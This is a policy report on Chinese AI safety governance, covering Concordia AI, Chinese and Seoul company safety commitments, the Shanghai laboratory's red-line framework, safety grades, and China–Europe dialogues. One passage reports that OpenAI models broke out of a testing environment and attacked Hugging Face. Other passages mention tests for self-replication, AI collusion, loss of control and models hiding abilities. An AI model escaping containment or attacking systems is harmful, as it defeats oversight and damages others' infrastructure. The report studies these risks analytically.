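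Little is public about Concordia AI's earlier consulting work. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, a speaker's biography, says he has advised "some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks", but does not name any. It is unclear whether they paid, and whether he advised them through Concordia AI or independently.

Tse's public profiles don't mention Concordia AI's income or funders either. This matters because Concordia AI also scores companies' models, and readers comparing two developers' scores would want to know if one of them was paying it for advice. There is no sign that this has happened, but the Safe AI Forum is easier to check because its American funders publish their grants.

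The size of the staff is uncertain too. Five people from Concordia AI chaired discussions at its 2024 forum in Shanghai: Tse, Duan Yawen, Fang Liang, Jason Zhou and Kwan Yee Ng. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of its newsletter in 2026. This is at least seven people over two years, and probably others whose work is less visible.

Concordia AI has close ties to Western institutes. Tse is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Kwan Yee Ng is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting of IDAIS. The initiative's director, Robert Trager, spoke at Concordia AI's 2024 forum and co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Concordia AI, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute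 of Technology.

In China, Tse advises the World AI Conference, belongs to the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance and serves as an expert for a national think tank, according to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*. The alliance published the Chinese companies' safety commitments in December 2024, so he may have had a chance to comment on them. But the profile doesn't give the date he joined the committee, and nobody has documented a contribution.

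### From newsletters to model tests

Much of Concordia AI's public work explains Chinese research and policy to foreigners. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covered January to March 2025, reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had already analysed those commitments in January, so foreigners did not depend on Concordia AI to hear about them. The newsletter is probably more useful for documents that few foreign analysts would notice. *AI Safety in China #23*, for instance, describes a standards body's guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents.

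In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a Time magazine article for American readers, Tse argues against the idea that the United States can neglect AI safety because China does. He also co-edited a book for Chinese readers on AI governance from a global perspective, published by Tongji University Press.

Concordia AI also convenes meetings, including a forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, opened the forum. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who have all taken part in IDAIS.

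According to Concordia AI (2024), the speakers agreed that existing safety tests were inadequate but proposed different remedies. Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third, the share IDAIS signatories had called for in Oxford. Chris Meserole, who had left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of Western developers, wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that everyone meant the same thing by terms like "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

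Cuéllar and Xue both acknowledged that the American and Chinese governments may have gone into their official talks that May with different expectations. Ryan Hass later said something similar about those talks. Concordia AI's account of the event names no speaker who was working for a Chinese AI company. Foreign experts could meet Chinese officials, professors and state laboratories at the event, but apparently had little chance to question the companies that release most Chinese models.

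Concordia AI's third activity is speaking at international meetings and contributing to international reports. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Tse called for the world to "broker consensus around international AI safety red lines", two months after scientists signed their red lines in Beijing. Ng was a writer for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists her as a contributor. Writers can make sure that a report covers Chinese research.

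Advising developers is the hardest of Concordia AI's activities to document. The clearest example is the July 2025 risk management framework, which it wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also scores models from the outside, whether or not their developers want advice, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It launched the platform's second version on 19 July 2026.

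Most of this information about Concordia AI's influence comes from Concordia AI itself or from biographies that its staff probably supplied. These sources show that well-known people accept its invitations, but not what those people did afterwards. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) give an outside view in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, calling the framework and the model tests based on it "a significant step forward" for Chinese risk evaluation. They know the field well, though they also work in the same circles (Singer is listed with Ng as a contributor to the 2026 report). They assess the quality of the work but do not claim that any private developer changed a decision because of Concordia AI, and there is no public evidence that one did.

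### What companies promised in Seoul and in China

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Singer reports that the drafters had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others may have known about the text and decided not to sign. A second Chinese developer, 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

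AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains the commitments in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and set out what the company will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, which weakens the commitments.

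Seven months after the Seoul summit, the AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. CAICT, the state-affiliated institute whose staff signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, announced the commitments.

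AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English text of the commitments, in which the companies promised to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations and do safety research. The commitments go further than the Seoul commitments in some respects. They include suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which are important to Chinese developers and which the Seoul commitments do not cover. The companies also promised to encrypt operational data, test their infrastructure for security weaknesses and prepare procedures for security incidents.

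The Chinese commitments are much weaker than the Seoul commitments on thresholds and on when to stop. If a company discovered just before a release that its model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, and that none of its safeguards worked, the Seoul commitments would require it to withhold the model. Companies that have signed only the Chinese commitments have promised to have a process for reducing risks and to inform the public about potential dangers, but not to withhold a model in this situation.

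For large models, the Chinese signatories said they would give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They also promised red-teaming before each release, but a company could do that without testing for weapons risks, and so might not discover them.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry. This is plausible, though he doesn't cite anyone who took part in the drafting.

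The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closer to the Seoul approach.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk, explains them and gives examples | Each company defines "realistic safety risk baselines" | Red lines for intolerable risk and yellow lines for early warning |
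| Testing before release | Companies assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Companies red-team models before each release or update | Test results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone |
| Outside checks | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain what role outsiders play | Companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but name no evaluator | The laboratory has tested other developers' models, but they need not act on the results |
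| Duty to stop | Companies do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | None | The red zone means suspending development, deployment or both |

Unlike the commitments that companies signed for themselves in Seoul or in China, the framework is a method for others to use. However strict it is, it has no effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba until they adopt it or a regulator makes them.

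### How a threshold in the framework works

The Shanghai laboratory's test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven areas. Five, including cyberattacks and self-replication, overlap with the Beijing red lines. The other two are persuasion and manipulation, and collusion between AI systems.

The analysis of each area covers the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible.

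The following cyberattack scenario and its figures are invented to show how the steps fit together. The model runs as a software agent that can execute commands and use the internet. The threat is a criminal who can write simple programs but has never broken into a network. The relevant capability is finding a weakness in a company's network and completing an attack without expert help.

A tester builds ten replicas of company networks and lets the model attack each one. The laboratory has set the yellow line at three successful attacks and the red line at eight. The current model succeeds once, which puts it in the green zone, so the developer can release it and keep monitoring it.

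The next version succeeds four times and enters the yellow zone. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, and in a new test it succeeds only once. Whether it is now safe to release depends on how people will access it. The refusals may hold up reasonably well if the model stays on the developer's servers, but if the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals, and the earlier result of four successes is the better guide. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so testing an open model against the threshold only with safeguards in place could make it look much safer than it is.

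A third version succeeds nine times, which puts it in the red zone, so the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. If it suspends only deployment, its engineers can keep training the model and running it internally. Keeping a model off the market does not remove every danger, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a testing environment.

The framework also follows what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law". Wang Yingchun, a governance researcher at the laboratory, explained at the 2024 forum that capability and safety should advance at a ratio of about one to one, like a line that rises at 45 degrees on a graph. There is no common unit for measuring the two, so a developer could claim to meet this ratio after almost any amount of safety work. Outsiders can more easily check a specific limit, such as a red line at eight successful attacks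 out of ten.

When the laboratory applied the framework in 2025, none of the models crossed a red line. A year later, Concordia AI announced that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform uses its own scoring method, so those models had not necessarily entered the framework's red zone.

### What Chinese developers have published

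By November 2025 at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

The problem is not limited to Chinese developers. Ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories are on METR's list. Zhipu is missing, but so are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues likewise described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide, and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

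It is harder to tell whether companies kept the Chinese commitments. The alliance's members restated them in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Elmgren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader commented under their article that it was "highly misleading". Linking to a CAICT page as evidence, the reader said that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had reason to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the reader is right, we can infer little from DeepSeek's absence. But the Chinese commitments barely require a danger threshold, so a company can describe how it carries them out without setting one.

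The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which an American non-profit published in July with evidence up to 3 June. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself abroad, still had no published safety framework. Seven experts graded nine companies on the American scale from A to F:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall |
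|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did poorly, but Mistral scored lowest overall and xAI also failed. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some useful preparation for incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions.

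The grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do, and the institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A developer that tests thoroughly for a Chinese regulator but publishes nothing would get a bad grade. The institute also campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and two of its reviewers, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, have signed IDAIS statements. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have put less weight on the missing frameworks, but it would still have noticed that they were missing.

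Western developers may be moving closer to Chinese developers on the duty to stop. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Chinese developers never made such a detailed promise, but they can now point out that the companies that did are backing away from it.

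Other organisations publish more about Chinese models than the developers do. CAICT, an evaluator with links to the state, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM) in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Most developers of leading Chinese models have not publicly called them high risk. CAICT later invited companies to register for another round in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also reports that a state-affiliated think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

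*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk scores in Concordia AI's own tests rose over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and later fell in some areas, including cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

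The signs of change inside the companies are hard to interpret. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reported that 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on the safety of AI agents that year. Later in 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. A staged release could give defenders time to prepare, which the IDAIS group had asked for in London, but companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

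ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team from 2023, and its tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads it. The department could well improve what ByteDance's models learn, but its reported tasks do not include testing whether the models could help with weapons or escape human control.

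### Why the promises look alike

Chinese and Western companies now use similar wording in their safety commitments, and a Chinese state laboratory tests for much the same dangers as Western evaluators. But the companies have not become more alike in how they publish their safety frameworks. A good explanation has to account for both the similarities and this difference.

Imitation best explains the wording of the Chinese commitments, which came seven months after the Seoul commitments and share several of their promises, in places almost word for word. The Seoul signatories wanted to use AI to help with "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese ones with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. He also sees a wider pattern of China launching its own versions of international initiatives so that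 the ideas have Chinese roots. For example, China published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit in 2023.

The Shanghai laboratory also borrowed methods. Elmgren and colleagues found that it ran tests with Inspect, a program from the British government's AI security institute. But imitation alone does not explain why the Chinese companies copied the safety teams and red-teaming but not the thresholds or the duty to stop.

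Domestic regulation helps explain that selection. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 generative AI systems with the government, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. The process resembles licensing and includes tests for prohibited content and discrimination. Companies already needed staff and procedures for registration, so promising to maintain a safety team and protect data required little extra work, whereas a public promise to halt a model would have been a new commitment.

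The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected the rules they work under, and that the companies showed little safety leadership of their own. Regulation probably matters in the West too, since the institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

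Company promises can also influence regulation. Singer points out that the AI Industry Alliance organised a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the December 2024 commitments could matter more as a starting point for regulation than as a promise by DeepSeek.

Chinese regulation is also starting to cover some frontier risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the development of a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a joint effort by leading experts on policy, evaluation and standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) lists practical measures in the second version, such as checks on outside tools and a way to restore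 an earlier version of a model. A third version followed in September 2026.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the testing required by the regulator checks conformity with the Party's definition of safety. Both can be right, since Clark was looking at the Shanghai laboratory's research and Lingua Sinica at what companies must do by law. A developer deciding how to use its testing budget probably puts the legal requirements first.

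Commercial need is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where customers might want reassurance. Z.ai and MiniMax also had to describe their business to investors when they listed their shares, and Concordia AI considers those disclosures a new source on how the companies think about safety. But a company could publish a framework to impress foreign customers, and neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had done so by June 2026, perhaps because customers care more about price and performance.

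The framework that Concordia AI co-wrote is the one well-documented result of advice from intermediaries. It is unclear how much Concordia AI added, because Western companies and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed similar thresholds, and neither Concordia AI nor the laboratory has described who contributed what. Concordia AI may have supplied knowledge of the Western frameworks and contacts with their authors, and may also have persuaded the laboratory to publish sooner or in more detail.

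The framework could still influence companies through national standards. In 2026 Zhou became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards. Concordia AI reports that the group's vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and officials from security and emergency-response bodies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. If the group turned the laboratory's thresholds into a standard that regulators enforced, Chinese developers would have to follow rules that Concordia AI helped to write, but there is so far no public evidence that the group plans such a standard.

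At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, recommended "safety in parallel" over "safety by agreement" as a way to make such changes without a treaty. Experts in both countries would compare good practice, each country would apply it at home, and a political agreement could come later. The Shanghai framework fits this idea well. The weakness of this approach is that each side can choose the parts it likes, as the Chinese companies did when they left out the duty to stop.

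### Working with Beijing's tolerance

Concordia AI needs the Chinese government's goodwill more than the foreign organisations do. If Brookings offends the Chinese government, it may lose access to Chinese experts, but it can keep publishing in Washington. Concordia AI could lose its forum, Tse's committee seats and possibly its freedom to operate in Beijing. It could continue from its Singapore office, but it would be much less useful to foreigners without its contacts in China.

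Concordia AI publishes findings that Chinese companies and officials may dislike. It has given worse risk scores to DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax than to GPT and Claude. When China added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law, Concordia AI wrote that the clause created no new binding duties for developers and did not directly address specific AI risks.

But these criticisms are technical, and they ask for more of something the government already says it wants. Concordia AI is more cautious about political censorship. Its review of 2024 describes the tests in the registration process as covering "content, discrimination, and other domestic Chinese concerns". Lingua Sinica says more bluntly that the regulator's tests measure conformity with the Party's definition of safety. Concordia AI's neutral wording may simply suit a newsletter for specialists, but a foreign reader who relied on it alone could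 underestimate how much of Chinese AI safety work is about controlling speech.

This closeness may make Concordia AI useful to a foreign organisation that wants to know whether a proposal would be acceptable in Beijing, because Concordia AI has good reason to understand what the limits are. It is a weaker source on whether those limits are justified. Tse's argument that China takes AI safety seriously calls for the same caution, because although he has better access to the evidence than most foreign commentators, he also has more to lose by reaching the opposite conclusion.

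Concordia AI depends on the American government too. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. Elmgren and colleagues note that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but expect it to discourage exchanges because its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. Concordia AI's work with the state-backed Shanghai laboratory gives it influence in China, but would become a problem for its American partners if Washington listed that laboratory too.

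## Europe as host, participant and possible mediator

Chinese organisations can turn to Europe when American partners hesitate to work with them. European countries have several roles in these dialogues, which sometimes conflict, since a government that hosts a meeting may have its own disputes with one of the participants.

Europe serves as neutral ground for meetings between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. After months of preparation, they left without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neutral venues can also be outside Europe. DefenseScoop reported that the unofficial group on military AI was meeting in Thailand at about the same time.

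Europeans also supply scientists and money. The clearest example is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government started and Chinese experts contribute to.

European governments have their own interests in dealing with China. The European Union (EU) opened negotiations with Beijing in June 2026 over a trade deficit of roughly €1 billion a day, according to The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table*. Neither Washington nor Beijing would see a negotiator in that position as impartial.

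### What China signed at Bletchley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and inviting China was politically awkward. The government officially described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). An opinion article in the South China Morning Post cited accusations of espionage in Parliament and a warning from MI5, the security service, that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), a week before the summit, that a serious strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power.

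Unofficial contacts played some part in the preparations. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had worked a lot with the Chinese government that summer and had also done "some track 2 work" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He did not say whom he had met unofficially or whether those conversations changed the final text.

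China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes a definition of frontier AI, which Clifford said had been contentious before the summit. The signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. They agreed that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

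The declaration turns these ideas into a public statement by governments, but goes no further. It contains no danger thresholds and no duty to stop, and it lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Clifford confirmed that it creates no formal obligations. After the summit, Sunak told his critics that they had been wrong to think China would never agree (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He was right that China would sign, but the text was so flexible that signing committed Beijing to little.

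China also agreed to take part in an international report on the science of AI safety. It did not join the summit's most practical agreement, in which nine developers promised to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The governments involved were the G7 and a few partners, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia. When an MP asked whether China had refused to sign, Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the British had always planned to hold that session without China.

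He gave two reasons. The first was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so each side's governments had their own companies to deal with. The second was that Britain and China lacked the security cooperation that such intrusive testing requires.

The first reason is weaker now. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, fell from around 70% to around 30% in a year, while cheap Chinese models gained ground. Europeans now use Chinese models that the Bletchley testing agreement never covered. The lack of security cooperation remains and was probably always the bigger obstacle.

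### How Chinese experts take part in the science report

The International AI Safety Report is the longest-lasting product of Bletchley that includes China. Under the original plan, as Clifford described it to MPs, each country at the summit would nominate experts from outside government, mostly academics, without large commercial interests. Yoshua Bengio, as chair, would bring them together and set the agenda. A small secretariat, which Clifford expected to sit in the British science ministry, would draft the report. It would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations.

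The panel's experts work outside government, but governments nominate them, so Beijing has some control over who represents Chinese science. Clifford was therefore only partly right to call this a track-two process.

Three leading Chinese scientists also helped oversee the first full edition, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). They include Zeng Yi, who sat on the advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported over 100 experts, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

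Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for China to participate. A Chinese nominee can accept the evidence that AI models help people write virology protocols without endorsing any limit on Chinese models. But governments can also support the report without acting on its findings. Stephen Clare, the lead writer, told China Daily that the report was originally meant to give decision-makers a shared base of evidence, because they had little agreement on the technical facts. By that standard, the report can succeed without leading to any rules.

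One MP worried in 2023 that such a report would be out of date by the time 28 people had agreed on it. The organisers have since published shorter updates between editions. These help, but AI models still change faster than a panel of this size can write about them.

### China's answer to the safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had one. The institutes formed an international network that left China out at first, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains.

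Singer and colleagues use dozens of interviews to trace how Chinese experts responded. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists reacted enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese institute. The following month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some took as a sign of support. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

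The solution was a coalition. On 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, its organisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI lists the founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are state-backed laboratories
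- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two think tanks affiliated with the government

Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chaired the event, which I-AIIG organised with the Qi Zhi Institute. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in talks with its foreign counterparts. The audience included people from the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Frontier Model Forum.

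CnAISDA is comparable to foreign institutes in diplomacy but not in testing. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research team or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Some members test models, but the association does not. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results therefore still has to approach the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another member, though CnAISDA is now an obvious place to ask for an introduction.

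The association's launch document is surprisingly specific about extreme risks for such a loose organisation. The English version calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice had proposed such thresholds five months earlier. Andrew Yao, one of the IDAIS founders, spoke at the Paris launch, so he may well have supplied the idea.

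The Chinese version also mentions red lines and existential risks, but it calls only for early warning about such systems and has no word for "thresholds". A warning could be a matter of judgement, without anyone having to define and measure a level as they would for a threshold. It therefore matters which language version is being read when the document is cited as common wording.

With the launch, China's best-connected safety experts had come to Europe offering to discuss catastrophic risks just as Western governments were losing interest in them. France had shifted the summit's focus from safety to economic opportunity, and neither the French nor the Indian counterpart institute, both announced that January, mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. China sent a vice premier and signed the summit's final statement, as did about 60 others, but not the United States or Britain.

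Even the experts' message was mixed. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, told a forum in Paris that AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). But in a newspaper article that week, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open models, arguing that people can find problems in them more easily. Her argument has some merit, but it also suits China, whose leading developers publish their models.

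### Europe's own unofficial talks with China

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the Geneva mediator behind the draft code of conduct for military AI, also runs the best-documented series of unofficial talks between Chinese and European experts. It began working in China in 2008. Through its work on the code, the centre wanted Chinese, American and other experts to move away from their countries' public positions before AI-enabled weapons became too common to restrict. *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* claims only that the experts agreed that considering such restrictions could make the systems safer.

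The European series followed in 2024 and 2025, when the centre and Tsinghua's CISS held four dialogues. People from think tanks, international organisations, universities and technology companies took part. The hosts published the results in CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In one scenario, set at sea, a military system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship, perhaps because its training data contained too few ships of that kind. An officer under time pressure accepts the advice. The two countries have no standard procedure for contacting each other about such an incident, so a software error could turn into a confrontation. The participants concluded that militaries should slow down some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgement. The other scenario, set on land, raised the question of who is responsible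 when an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm: the designers, the operator or the people who were supposed to supervise.

The participants recommended introducing confidence-building measures in stages, starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, then moving on to sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents. These proposals are sensible but less specific than some from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms. The hosts also recommended inviting defence and foreign ministry staff as observers, which suggests that officials had not attended regularly. The summary names no participants or funders. It concentrates on military AI and does not cover how to test frontier models for loss of control.

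British contacts with China deal more directly with frontier AI, though most look like visits rather than a standing dialogue. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, led a delegation to a roundtable on AI safety at Tsinghua on 8 January 2025, as I-AIIG (2025) reported. In December a delegation from the UK National Committee on China discussed frontier risks there with Xue and a co-founder of the Chinese company RealAI. The visitors included Paul Clifford, whom I-AIIG (2025) identified as co-chair of the committee's "AI Governance Dialogue". That name suggests a continuing channel, but little else about it is public. Tsinghua and Oxford experts also appeared together at the Blavatnik School of Government's *Public Roundtable on AI Governance in China* (2026), but an open event is poorly suited to confidential discussion.

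One meeting may have helped to prepare official talks between China and the UK. On 14 January 2025, the British official Chris Jones led a delegation to a lunch at Tsinghua with Chinese researchers and officials (I-AIIG, 2025). The mix of researchers and officials made it a track 1.5 meeting. Four months later Jones co-chaired an official meeting (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes as the two governments' first dialogue on AI. The lunch gave Jones a chance to find out what the Chinese side wanted to discuss, but nobody has said that it influenced the agenda. The governments met again in May 2026 and agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI governance (MLex, *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination*, 2026).

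Britain's official channel with China may be one reason it has so little unofficial dialogue with the country on frontier safety, since unofficial talks are most useful when governments cannot talk. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, had urged the foreign secretary to raise AI safety in Beijing as one of the few areas open to cooperation.

The most likely reason for the apparent lack of a separate EU-China forum is that Chinese experts who want to understand frontier models learn more from Americans. European scientists can also meet Chinese colleagues through IDAIS, so they have less need for a forum of their own. Private EU-China channels may well exist, since organisers often keep such meetings quiet.

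### What Singapore did differently

In April 2025 Singapore convened Chinese and Western researchers to agree on what AI safety research should cover. Tse of Concordia AI and Heide of the Safe AI Forum contributed. The resulting Singapore Consensus built on the International AI Safety Report and divided the field into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

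The participants agreed on research questions, which is easier than agreeing on rules. A Chinese and an American laboratory can both want a better way to detect whether a model is hiding an ability, even if they would never accept the same limit on releasing a model. Neither had to change a policy or share its models to endorse the list of questions.

Singapore's relationships also helped. It took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing that excluded China, and signed a cooperation agreement on AI safety with Britain in November 2024, according to ITU. It has also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, as Singer and colleagues note. Singapore therefore has practical ties with both camps rather than standing apart from them, and a researcher from either side can attend its meetings without seeming to join the other.

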